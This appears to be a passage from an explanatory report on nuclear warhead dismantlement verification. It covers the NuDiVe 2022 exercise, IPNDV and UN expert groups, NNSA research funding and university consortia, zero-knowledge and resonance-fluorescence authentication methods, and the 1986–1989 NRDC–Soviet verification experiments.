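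The *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains separate reports by the hosts, the inspectors and a team of independent evaluators. The hosts played officials of Ipindovia, a fictional nuclear-armed state that had invited foreign inspectors to verify the dismantling of one warhead. The inspectors came from several countries. The exercise used radioactive substitutes for the nuclear material so that the detectors would respond, and left out the explosives.

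The controlled area had a dismantlement room, a measurement room and an equipment room. Inspectors first sealed possible escape routes and searched the dismantlement and measurement rooms for radiation. They then measured the warhead in its container with TRIS, an American device that compares an object's radiation with a stored template. After dismantlement, they were supposed to put an electronic seal on the container of nuclear material before it left the dismantlement room. Finally, they would make a new template of that container and search the room again.

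The sealing went wrong because the hosts believed that the only laptop able to activate the seal had to stay in the equipment room. They proposed taking the container to the laptop, and the one inspector present agreed without consulting his team leader. The unsealed container went into a room that nobody had searched for radioactive material or hiding places, because the room was never meant to hold radioactive material.

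The inspectors later reviewed the security footage, which showed that everyone had left the container unattended for a time. One host came in, rummaged through a box and left. He later leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal. A second inspector then arrived and sent most of the hosts out, but the only camera pointing at the container froze and went blank for about 20 minutes. The container also stood on a cart that nobody had measured separately, so material could have left the building attached to it.

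The inspectors concluded that they could not confidently rule out that someone had diverted the material. The hosts disagreed, saying that one or two inspectors had always had the container in sight and that nobody could have removed anything under the circumstances. The inspectors' account of the footage contradicts the first claim. Under the fictional treaty, the dispute would go to an international commission.

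Nothing in the three reports suggests that anyone had planned a diversion. If nobody had, a state that kept its promise ended the week without proof of it because of a misunderstanding about a laptop. The inspectors were still right to refuse, because a host that wanted to steal the material could have staged the same misunderstanding. In the 2009 exercise in Norway, inspectors had reported high confidence even though the hosts lost control of part of the process and some seals failed. The lapses were different, but the contrasting verdicts suggest that the two teams also used different standards for confidence.

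### What the evaluators found

The evaluators traced many of the problems to preparation. The COVID-19 pandemic had repeatedly changed the teams and left them smaller than planned, and some equipment arrived too late for a dry run. TRIS was shaken so badly in transit that its American specialists had to reassemble it. Many players did not know the full procedures well enough to use the checklist, and the two documents sometimes contradicted each other, for instance on the number of inspectors for a task.

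The number of inspectors per task took up a surprising amount of the negotiations. The hosts at first insisted on one. The inspectors were overheating in their protective suits and wanted a colleague nearby in case someone collapsed, and to act as a second witness in any dispute. The hosts offered one of their own people instead, which solved the safety problem but left the inspector without a witness. Eventually the hosts accepted a second inspector, who could watch and give an opinion but not do any verification work. Even so, at one point during the sealing, six hosts were in the room with a single inspector. The evaluators recommended that inspectors always work in pairs.

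The evaluators were more worried about the equipment than about the missing seal. The laptop connected to the seal was not on the agreed list, and nobody had checked it. When it failed, the hosts quickly replaced it with another unchecked laptop. Either laptop might have put malicious code into the seal, and a seal that reports its own condition is useless once someone has altered its software. Inspectors had also failed to keep TRIS under continuous observation. The evaluators considered this lapse far more serious than the possible loss of one warhead's material, because a tampered device could accept fakes in every later inspection.

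The inspectors said that TRIS, the electronic seal and a camera that makes images from gamma rays made the inspection more efficient and gave them more evidence. The new equipment may well have worked as intended, but it didn't protect the inspection from a decision two people made in a corridor. The evaluators recommended that nobody in the controlled area depart from the procedures without approval from the team's command room.

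Steinar Høibråten, a Norwegian scientist who had earlier presented the joint research with Britain, was one of the inspection team leaders at NuDiVe. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports his view that the hands-on work had revealed difficulties, such as managing time, that people could not have discovered at a desk. The 2022 exercise supports this view, as the team completed only two of the three procedural steps it had planned for the first full day of inspection.

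### Ipindovia's 500 warheads

The third phase began in 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace. At first one group studied inspections from the host's side, another studied them from the inspectors' side, and a third worked on technology. After two years the Partnership reorganised the groups around Ipindovia, which now had an arsenal of 500 warheads. One group worked out how to verify the arsenal's reduction to zero, and another how to verify that it stayed at 500. A third considered general questions, such as how much each measure adds to confidence, and the technology group continued.

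This extended the work from a single dismantlement to an arsenal, where small failures add up. If inspectors lose track of one container in every hundred, they will be unsure about five warheads by the time Ipindovia has dismantled them all. Verifying that Ipindovia has no more than 500 warheads is a different task, because inspectors have to find out whether it has warheads it never declared, and they can't learn that by following declared warheads through a plant.

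After ten years, Switzerland and the United States presented the main conclusion that the Partnership had identified "a substantial toolkit" of procedures and technologies for verifying reductions or limits. They said in the same paper that conceptual and technical development was still needed. In June 2025 the members met in Oslo to refine papers on confidence and on how to make disarmament irreversible. They also identified possible future work, including exercises in verifying transport and wider use of satellites and other national intelligence. The phase produced a more complete set of options and scenarios, but apparently no decision on which combination of measures would be good enough.

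The third phase was due to end in 2025, and the members hoped to launch a fourth in early 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. In March 2026 the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace still described the Partnership as studying verification, and in April Mayhew and colleagues urged governments to support it.

The present American role is also unclear. The State Department founded and led the Partnership. As late as 2024, in a joint paper, the United States asked NPT members to endorse the Partnership's work and called it equally important for all states to support verification work in other forums. In 2025 the United States voted against the largest new effort of that kind, at the United Nations. The vote makes continued American leadership less certain, though it does not show that the United States has left the Partnership.

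### The United Nations groups

A 2016 General Assembly resolution brought disarmament verification into the UN system and led to two groups of governmental experts, the first meeting in 2018 and 2019 and the second in 2022 and 2023. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* presents the groups as a continuation of the technical work of the IPNDV and the UK–Norway Initiative. Members of the second group took part in a personal capacity, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Director Andreas Persbo Participates in the 4th Session*. Both groups agreed on reports by consensus. The first considered how verification could help to advance disarmament, and the second took up further questions about verification, though there was no treaty to apply the answers to.

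Norway and Brazil then proposed a more technical body, and in December 2025 the General Assembly voted to create a group of 21 experts chosen for their technical knowledge. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the group will hold four two-week meetings in Geneva and Vienna, starting in January 2027 and finishing by September 2029. Its programme covers much of the 14-step model, including the removal and dismantlement of deployed warheads and the conversion of nuclear material with classified properties. It also includes checking whether a state that says it has given up its last weapon has declared all its nuclear material.

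The vote was 170 to 2, with Iran and Israel abstaining. Russia and the United States, which have the largest arsenals and the most experience inspecting each other's, voted against the resolution. China neither opposed it nor abstained. In a paper for NPT members that year, China had supported effective verification in principle but wanted the parties to each agreement to negotiate the specific measures.

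### Progress on paper

Efforts like the Partnership are commonly suspected of letting nuclear-armed governments appear to work on disarmament while they keep or expand their arsenals. The American and Swiss paper gives some grounds for this suspicion. It states that the members, by participating in the Partnership, had taken effective measures toward their disarmament-related obligations under the NPT. By that reasoning, attending meetings about how to verify disarmament can count as progress toward it.

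Meanwhile, the United States dismantled 1,837 warheads between 2015 and 2023, according to its own figures, reproduced by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The annual number fell to 69 in 2023. About 2,000 more retired warheads were waiting to be dismantled. Yet NTI noted in 2022 that there had never been a multilateral effort to verify the dismantling of a warhead. American officials would have had serious security objections to foreign inspectors at a weapons plant. Still, the United States led the Partnership and had plenty of opportunities to try at least a few seals and door monitors on real dismantlements.

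The Partnership's supporters have also sometimes made its results sound firmer than they were. The first phase found that monitored dismantlement "should" be possible, with tough challenges remaining. NTI's *New Interactive Graphic Illustrates Verifiable Path* restated this as "yes, it is possible", though it repeated the more careful wording a few lines later. NTI's article on NuDiVe said the exercises had demonstrated that countries with and without nuclear weapons could create a process with credible verification. It reported an American official's praise for the exercises' success but did not mention that the inspectors in 2022 had refused to confirm the result.

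Supporters mainly reply that the Partnership trains people and gives non-nuclear states a part in verification. María Antonieta Jáquez, a Mexican disarmament official, welcomed it as a good space for dialogue between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Mayhew and colleagues warn that, with negotiations stalled, future negotiators may lack the skills they need. Seismology provides a precedent, since the Group of Scientific Experts kept working for nearly two decades before governments negotiated the test ban treaty that adopted its design.

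That group, though, included scientists from the Soviet bloc, whose countries would later be subject to the system. The Partnership is mostly training people from countries that would not be parties to the next agreement between the United States, Russia and China. Their skills would be more useful in a multilateral treaty or an international inspectorate, both of which seem further off. Skills also fade. The teams in the 2019 NuDiVe exercise had prepared together alongside Partnership meetings. In 2022, after two years of mostly virtual contact, the evaluators found that some participants did not understand their own roles.

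A working group under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most non-nuclear members of the NPT support and every nuclear-armed state rejects, has questioned how much of this expertise is necessary. In January 2025 its chairs argued that verification should be as simple as possible and that inspectors would not need access to secret weapon information. Inspectors would concentrate on fissile material, with the IAEA monitoring it and the plants that make it. This avoids much of the trouble with information barriers if a state is giving up its whole arsenal, but it helps much less if the state is keeping, say, 500 warheads, because those weapons and the material inside them stay secret.

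The training seems worthwhile, and the exercises have exposed faults that would have been embarrassing in a real inspection. This does not show that the Partnership has brought reductions closer, but there is also little reason to think that ending it would make governments disarm sooner. The suspicion that it substitutes for disarmament is strongest where governments count participation as disarmament. Those governments could respond by letting the Partnership's inspectors test the chain-of-custody procedures on a few weapons already awaiting dismantlement, which could be done without revealing a warhead's design.

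## United States funding for laboratories and university consortia

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants and laboratories, pays for much of the United States' verification research. Most of the money goes to detecting foreign weapons programmes and nuclear tests, and much less goes to checking warheads cooperatively under a treaty. Testing inspectors' seals on a real weapon in the United States would also require NNSA's consent.

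### The budget

Congress gives NNSA separate appropriations for weapons and for nonproliferation. In fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, weapons received $20.4 billion and nonproliferation received $2.37 billion, according to the Department of Energy. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for 35% more for weapons and 1% more for nonproliferation. The nonproliferation appropriation also covers counterterrorism and emergency response. Funding for those would grow by 29%, while funding for the nonproliferation programmes themselves would fall by 10%. Members of Congress brought up the proposed cuts at hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

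About a third of the nonproliferation money goes to a research office, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides its budget as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
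| Nuclear detonation detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Forensics | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation stewardship | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| Total for the research office | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |

The first line pays for ways of finding and studying foreign weapons programmes. The second funds seismology research and satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, much as ARPA did under Project Vela. Forensics traces where intercepted nuclear material or a bomb came from. Stewardship preserves skills that the laboratories have been losing since the Cold War, such as hands-on experience with uranium enrichment. This line has grown fastest, partly because Congress gave the office $62 million more in 2026 than the administration had requested.

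Disarmament verification has no separate budget line here. The clearest funding for it was in Nuclear Verification, a programme in another NNSA office, Nonproliferation and Arms Control. The programme develops equipment for monitoring warheads and keeps experts ready to negotiate and carry out agreements. It received $70.8 million in 2025, and the administration requested $65.2 million for 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The two detection lines together received almost nine times as much in 2025. The $70.8 million also funded work on chemical weapons and on plants that produce nuclear material.

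The 2027 request includes this programme in a broader line, Monitoring and Verification, which also covers work on IAEA safeguards for civilian nuclear material. That line received $102.8 million in 2026, and the administration asked for $104.0 million for 2027. The 2025 figure for the broader line is $118.1 million, so the old programme seems to have made up about 60% of it. If that share has stayed the same, the 2027 request contains roughly $62 million for nuclear verification.

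The research office also does some work on warheads. The National Academies' 2021 review of the field, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification*, called NNSA's arms control work a "modest portfolio" and recommended that NNSA treat the subject as a core part of its research whether or not anyone was negotiating a treaty.

The office's 2027 plans include monitoring how other countries assemble, store, move and dismantle their warheads, but the Department of Energy describes this as independent monitoring that supports warfighting and intelligence as well as nonproliferation. Some of the detectors might be useful in an inspection, but the hardest problem in warhead authentication is protecting the other country's secrets. An intelligence agency has no reason to do that, so money spent on its tools does little to solve the problem.

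### What the universities get

NNSA's main university programme pays for consortia, groups of universities that work with the national laboratories. Each recent award is worth up to $5 million a year for five years. Three consortia are funded from the proliferation detection budget and a fourth from forensics. The first three therefore receive at most $15 million a year, about 5% of that budget and less than 2% of the research office's total.

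Under NNSA's *Consortia for Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2023), the notice inviting applications for the 2024 awards, the grant pays only the universities. The laboratories get a separate sum for managing the relationship, but have to pay for their research and mentoring from existing budgets. Universities are supposed to prove the basic science, and the laboratories then develop it into something an agency can use.

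The consortium pays for students' time at a laboratory, while the mentor's existing project pays for the mentor's time, according to guidance from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. Professors are also expected to visit, typically for four to eight weeks. The National Academies found that the laboratories bore most of the cost of supervising students and recommended that NNSA pay mentors directly. The current arrangement gives busy laboratory scientists a reason not to take on students, even when the research is promising.

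Universities applying in 2023 had to pursue at least three of ten research objectives. One was verifying future arms control treaties, with an emphasis on high confidence and protecting secrets. Others included finding secret production of nuclear material, responding to nuclear accidents and improving radiation detectors. A consortium could therefore win the full $25 million without doing any disarmament verification.

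### From Michigan to Tennessee

The programme focused more on arms control in 2014. That March, NNSA announced a $25 million grant to the Consortium for Verification Technology, led by the University of Michigan, for research on arms control verification and nuclear safeguards. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant to Improve Nuclear Arms Control* reprints the announcement.

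The consortium had 13 universities and eight national laboratories, according to Princeton University. An even split among the universities would have given each about $385,000 a year. Princeton and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory together received $3.5 million over the five years, or $700,000 a year. *Sullivan has Share in Grants for Verifying Nuclear Arms Control* (Mumm, 2014) reports that Clair Sullivan, a radiation detection specialist at the University of Illinois, received $750,000 over the same period. That is $150,000 a year, perhaps enough for two graduate students and some equipment.

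NNSA gave another $25 million that year to a consortium led by North Carolina State University, which worked on detecting nuclear materials and analysing data. Oak Ridge Today (2014) lists Michigan and Illinois among the consortium's members, so the two groups' memberships overlapped. A third consortium, led by the University of California, Berkeley, covered nuclear science and security more generally.

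In 2019 Michigan won a second $25 million award for the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification, with 14 universities and 13 laboratories. The consortium's aims were now broader, and the University of Michigan (2019) said it would develop ways to identify bomb material, find secret weapons facilities and detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. NNSA also started a five-year, $25 million consortium led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to Georgia Tech's *$25 Million Award Will Support Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D, Education* (2019).

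Michigan no longer appears to lead a consortium. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*, a page from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, once listed Michigan's group among four active ones. But when NNSA made its next awards in June 2024, they went to Georgia Tech and the University of Tennessee. The Berkeley group won a renewal in December 2025 and held its opening meeting the following March. These three match the number that the proliferation detection budget now supports:

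| Lead university | Latest award | Universities | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 2024, up to $25 million | 12 | 12 |
| Tennessee | 2024, up to $25 million | 15 | 8 |
| Berkeley | 2025, $25 million | 9 | 6 |

NNSA (2024) and its announcement of the Berkeley renewal list all the members of the three current consortia. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) belongs to all three, while the University of Michigan and Princeton University belong to none, although Princeton's plasma laboratory is a partner in Georgia Tech's consortium. Michigan's consortium had warhead verification as its main purpose in 2014. No current consortium does, though researchers in them may still work on it.

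The fiscal 2027 budget includes a new competition for the fourth consortium, on nuclear forensics, but would cut funding for forensics research by a fifth.

### Students as the main product

NNSA officials have said openly that they want these grants to produce staff. In 2015 David LaGraffe, who ran the NNSA's proliferation detection office, said a primary goal was to develop the next generation of technical talent, according to Exchange Monitor. The 2023 notice describes trained professionals as the programme's direct outcome. Michigan's 2019 consortium planned to involve at least 200 students.

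According to NNSA, students in three consortia earned nearly 500 degrees over about a decade, and more than 140 people went on to careers at the national laboratories. That is a little over a quarter, if each placement was a different graduate. NNSA did not publish separate numbers for Michigan or say how many of those people went to work on arms control.

It is hard to tell whether this is a good result. Some of the graduates would have joined a laboratory anyway, and others may have taken useful jobs at the State Department or the IAEA. The National Academies thought the consortia were valuable and recommended continued funding, but found that NNSA had no benchmarks to measure them against. They also recommended that NNSA track how much of the consortia's research the laboratories and industry used. The training is useful even without a treaty, though, because a physicist who learns to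 build neutron detectors can also work on nuclear smuggling or accidents.

### A test borrowed from cryptography

Michigan's first consortium included work on an unusual method for authenticating warheads. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton had been developing it with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and they published it in *Nature* in 2014 as *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They wanted a measurement that would never record a warhead's secrets, unlike an information barrier, which measures the secrets and then hides them.

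They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts. He finds 100 marbles in each bucket, as he expected, so he learns nothing about how many were in the cups.

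If Alice is cheating and one cup holds only 25 marbles, she can prepare one bucket with 70 and the other with 75. But Bob decides how to pair the cups and buckets, and half the time he will choose the pairing that exposes her and count 95 and 105. If they repeat the game five times with fresh buckets, her chance of going undetected all five times is one in 32.

In the warhead test, neutrons replace the marbles. A generator fires 14-million-electronvolt neutrons at the container, and an array of detectors on the far side counts those that get through. Fewer neutrons pass through thick, dense parts than through thin ones, so the raw counts would form a rough picture of the weapon.

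The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that is hotter than its normal boiling point. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble that stays in place. The bubbles record the count without electronics, so nobody has to check a circuit board for a hidden memory chip.

The test would go like this:

1. Choose a reference warhead, as for any template measurement.
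2. Preload the detectors. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead should produce at each position. In private, the host gives each detector enough bubbles to bring the expected total to the same agreed number everywhere.
3. Let the inspector assign the preloaded sets at random, one to the reference warhead and another to the item under inspection.
4. Turn on the neutron beam and expose both objects in the same way.
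5. Count the bubbles together. A genuine item should give the agreed total at every position, apart from random variation.

### What the inspector sees

Suppose the agreed total is 10,000 bubbles. The numbers below are invented averages for three detector positions. In the fake, the host has removed some dense material from the centre and slightly changed the edge.

| Position | Preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
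|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense centre | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,600 |
| Middle layer | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Outer edge | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 8,950 | 9,950 |

The genuine warhead gives a flat result because the preload is highest exactly where the fewest neutrons get through. The fake disturbs that balance.

Real counts vary from one measurement to the next. Random events like these follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so an average of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100. A genuine item might give 10,074, 9,921 and 10,038, and about 95% of such readings would fall between 9,800 and 10,200. The fake's count at the centre is six standard deviations too high, which would almost never happen by chance. Its count at the edge is off by only half a standard deviation, which the inspector could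 not distinguish from noise.

An inspector with hundreds of detectors also has to allow for the occasional odd reading. Suppose there are 300 detectors and the inspector rejects an item if any reading is more than 400 away from 10,000. A genuine item would fail about 2% of the time. The detector behind the fake's centre would detect the fake about 97% of the time.

A shorter exposure would make this much harder. With a tenth as many neutrons and a tenth of the preload, the expected total would be 1,000 and the noise about 32. The fake's centre would produce only 60 extra bubbles, less than two standard deviations. The inspector needs enough neutrons to detect the smallest change that matters, but a host may object to a long exposure.

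The noise can also reveal secrets. If the host put exactly 8,000 bubbles in the centre detector every time, all the variation would come from the 2,000 neutrons passing through the warhead. The standard deviation would be about 45, compared with 95 at the edge. By repeating the test, an inspector could work out the warhead's structure from how much the totals varied. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly. The variances then add up to 10,000 in both places (8,000 plus 2,000 at the centre, 1,000 plus 9,000 at the edge), and the inspector sees the same noise everywhere.

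The secrecy holds only if the item matches the reference. When the fake's centre gives 10,600, the inspector learns something about how the fake differs from the reference. That may seem fair when the host is cheating, but an honest host who puts a warhead in its container slightly crooked could also reveal part of the warhead's outline. The host would therefore probably want to rehearse every measurement.

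A host might also build a fake that lets the same number of neutrons through. This is easier if the inspector measures from only one direction, so the inspector needs to measure from several. High-energy neutrons pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way, so a host might swap weapons-grade uranium for a less valuable kind. The designers therefore proposed also counting the neutrons that come out of the object, since some of them come from atoms that split inside it.

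The 2014 results came from computer simulations of a British test object made of nested rings of ordinary materials. In the simulations, the method could detect the removal of about half a kilogram of tungsten.

### Cubes in a box

The first physical test followed in 2016. Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico described it in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and stainless steel in a reference pattern, then in other patterns that represented fake warheads. They fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through each arrangement into preloaded bubble detectors. The detectors gave the expected flat result only when the pattern matched the reference.

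The experiment showed that preloading works with real neutrons and bubbles, which had been far from certain. But swapping steel and aluminium cubes is a rather crude form of cheating, since a steel cube of that size weighs about a kilogram and an aluminium one about a third as much. The experiment used no plutonium or uranium, and the researchers did not have to defend the system against weapons designers trying to fool it. An earlier test with a simulated warhead component had been harder in some ways.

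### The MIT method

*Physical Cryptographic Verification of Nuclear Warheads* (2016), by Scott Kemp, Areg Danagoulian, Ruaridh Macdonald and Jayson Vavrek at MIT, proposed verifying warheads with high-energy photons instead of neutrons. The method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nucleus of each isotope absorbs photons at a few characteristic energies and then emits photons. A beam that has passed through uranium-238 therefore has fewer photons left at the energies uranium-238 absorbs.

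After passing through the warhead, the beam hits a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining photons and re-emits them towards a detector, which is shielded from the warhead. The detector's count depends on both the warhead and the foil, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's composition can't separate their effects.

For example, suppose the foil would give 4,000 counts without a warhead in the way, and the warhead lets through a quarter of the relevant photons. The inspector sees about 1,000 counts, the same number that a 2,000-count foil and a warhead that lets through half would produce. The inspector then measures the next item with the same foil. If the count is again about 1,000, the items match. If the second item contains less uranium and lets through 30% of the photons, the count is about 1,200. The difference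 of 200 is a little over four times the combined noise of the two measurements.

The MIT method distinguishes isotopes better than simple neutron transmission does. But it needs an electron accelerator to make the beam and electronic detectors to read the energies. The inspector can see the recorded data because the foil has already disguised it, but both sides still have to trust the foil and make sure that nobody changes it between measurements. Like the Princeton test, the method uses template measurement and needs a genuine reference warhead.

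Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Danagoulian tested the idea in *Experimental Demonstration of an Isotope-Sensitive Warhead Verification Technique Using Nuclear Resonance Fluorescence* (2018). They used a beam of photons with energies up to 2.52 million electronvolts. The "genuine" objects contained depleted uranium, and the fakes had lead in its place. The two differed enough in their fluorescence near 2.2 million electronvolts that the researchers concluded the method could identify fakes with high confidence in realistic measurement times. These objects were closer to a weapon than steel cubes, but replacing uranium with lead is still much easier to detect than a small change in the isotopes of real weapon material.

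### What the laboratories have

Neither group could settle the matter on campus, because the consortia do unclassified research and a real test requires weapon components, whose shapes and contents are secret. The test also requires staff with security clearances, who can see the raw measurements and judge whether the disguised ones reveal anything secret. A physicist who has never seen a weapon design might not recognise a leak. The Los Alamos demonstration of 2000 was possible because the laboratory had both a real pit and cleared staff.

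The laboratories' staff are also better able to design a convincing fake, because they know which materials a weapons state could spare and which changes would be hardest to detect. The two university groups chose their own fakes, so their results have the same weakness as those of Field Test 34.

In a 2021 report, the National Academies judged that methods for confirming that an object is a warhead were not yet mature, especially those that needed a trusted information barrier. Secrecy rules and limited access to buildings and materials made development slow and expensive. The Defense Department, whose inspectors had the most practical experience, had shifted part of its research to other subjects. The Academies recommended a national test site where university, laboratory, industrial and foreign researchers could try their methods on real and substitute materials, and where a separate team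 would try to defeat those methods.

NNSA has something similar at its Pantex dismantlement plant. Its Monitoring and Verification Test Facility is meant for testing warhead monitoring equipment and holding exercises, though the budget documents include no commitment to give universities access. The Department of Energy planned to complete a major refurbishment there in fiscal 2026, but the fiscal 2027 request still lists it as work to complete.

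## Nongovernmental organisations as organisers of verification research

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often took federal agencies to court, recruited five American physicists who, acting as private citizens, measured a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in July 1989. NNSA has not promised its university consortia access to a real warhead. NRDC had also placed American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments had discussed putting seismographs on each other's territory, but they could not agree on how many.

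### An agreement with the Soviet Academy

In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda and said nobody could verify it. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told Frank von Hippel of Princeton that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its test site near Semipalatinsk. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an account by Velikhov's friends and partners, calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

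Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had come up with a similar idea while trying to count secret American tests. Seismometers on land outside the Nevada test site could have detected the small ones. But Cochran recalls in Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that he expected no donor would pay to monitor only the American side, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. He presented the plan at a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel organised in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May, Velikhov signed an agreement on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences with NRDC's chairman, the New York lawyer Adrian DeWind. It provided for three jointly staffed stations around each country's main test site.

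The project was private, but it needed help from both governments. Before the workshop, DeWind and Cochran briefed the State Department, whose deputy secretary replied with a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. American officials later granted an export licence in little more than a week. Cochran's accounts of the Soviet approval differ. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the day he signed. In 2026, Cochran said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

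The later version better fits what happened in July. The American team reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not go to the test area. Cochran and a Soviet academician then drafted a memorandum stating that the research did not depend on recording nuclear tests. With that concession, the Soviet authorities let the team leave for Kazakhstan.

NRDC had about a month to find the money. Cochran said in 1987 that NRDC had raised about $1 million in three weeks. He later remembered three foundations giving half a million dollars each after one meeting in New York. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments and ordered more than $600,000 worth of better ones. The first station opened on 9 July 1986, six weeks after the signing.

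### What the stations recorded

By the end of August the joint team had three stations running, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The first instruments stood on the surface. For the second set, Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there was less noise.

The stations never recorded a Soviet nuclear test at close range. The Soviet Union insisted on switching them off when it resumed testing in February 1987, although Cochran had told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected it to let them keep running. A military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the equipment. Another official came the day after to allow a restart, but the scientists often had trouble getting there, and in the first two months the stations were off about half the time. NRDC did receive advance notice of the tests, which the Soviet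 Union had never announced before.

Cochran argued that the loss didn't matter much, because the stations were meant to show that a network could detect secret tests. A 1986 study had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosion in a cavity. The calculation assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that high-frequency waves would travel well through its rock. Early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions, but Charles Archambeau, who co-wrote the study, also led the project's seismology, so the data were not an independent check on it.

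The signals from American explosions were probably the most useful. A P-wave weakens by the same proportion whether it travels from Nevada to Kazakhstan or the other way. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could use the size of the waves arriving in Kazakhstan to work out how much they had weakened along the path. It could then apply the result to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. This was directly relevant to the dispute over how much to correct Soviet magnitudes. Cochran reported that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

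In 1987 the team also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the test site to show how sensitive the stations were. NRDC invited three members of Congress and reporters to watch.

### Washington's reaction

In August 1986 Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues believe that the project revived congressional support for a test ban, but American testing continued.

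The administration made it hard for Soviet scientists to do their half of the work. NRDC invited five seismologists in September 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test site. Officials held up their visas until after the planned departure date. They then said the visitors could see the proposed sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method the administration wanted the Soviet Union to accept for measuring yields. If the visitors refused, they could stay for only seven days.

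The Soviet government refused the condition. Its experts thought CORRTEX results could be off by a factor of two or more if the other side gave poor information about the rock or the position of the cable. They also suspected the demonstration was meant to create an appearance of progress. So the Soviet seismologists went to California for a week and picked the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

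The administration imposed the same restrictions on a second group in 1987, and the three permanent Nevada stations opened only in April 1988. For almost two years, Americans worked at stations in Kazakhstan while their Soviet partners could not work at the ones in Nevada. The administration had a reasonable case for wanting better measurements of large Soviet tests, but seismologists who knew nothing about CORRTEX could hardly have settled that argument.

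Congress later moved the project to the Air Force, which paid the Scripps team for another year or two. By then NRDC was no longer involved.

### A warhead off Yalta

On a flight home from Nevada in 1988, Cochran and Velikhov chose their next experiment. Nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships, which were small and looked identical to conventional ones, were holding up the START negotiations. The two governments had agreed at their December 1987 summit to conduct joint experiments on verifying limits, but had not carried out any.

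Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a radiation detector could find a warhead. One institute director claimed a range of kilometres. American and Soviet physicists working together calculated a range of tens of metres for an unshielded warhead (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990, *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*).

The US Navy opposed a test at sea. According to *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran 1989), the Navy never confirmed or denied that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and it feared that allowing American scientists aboard a Soviet ship would set a precedent for Soviet inspectors aboard American ones. Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, also objected strongly to supplying the warhead. Gorbachev overruled him, Khariton later told von Hippel.

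On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in a launch tube above the deck. The Soviet navy had removed the other 15 missiles. American and Soviet teams tried seven kinds of detector. The American team placed a germanium gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the centre of the warhead.

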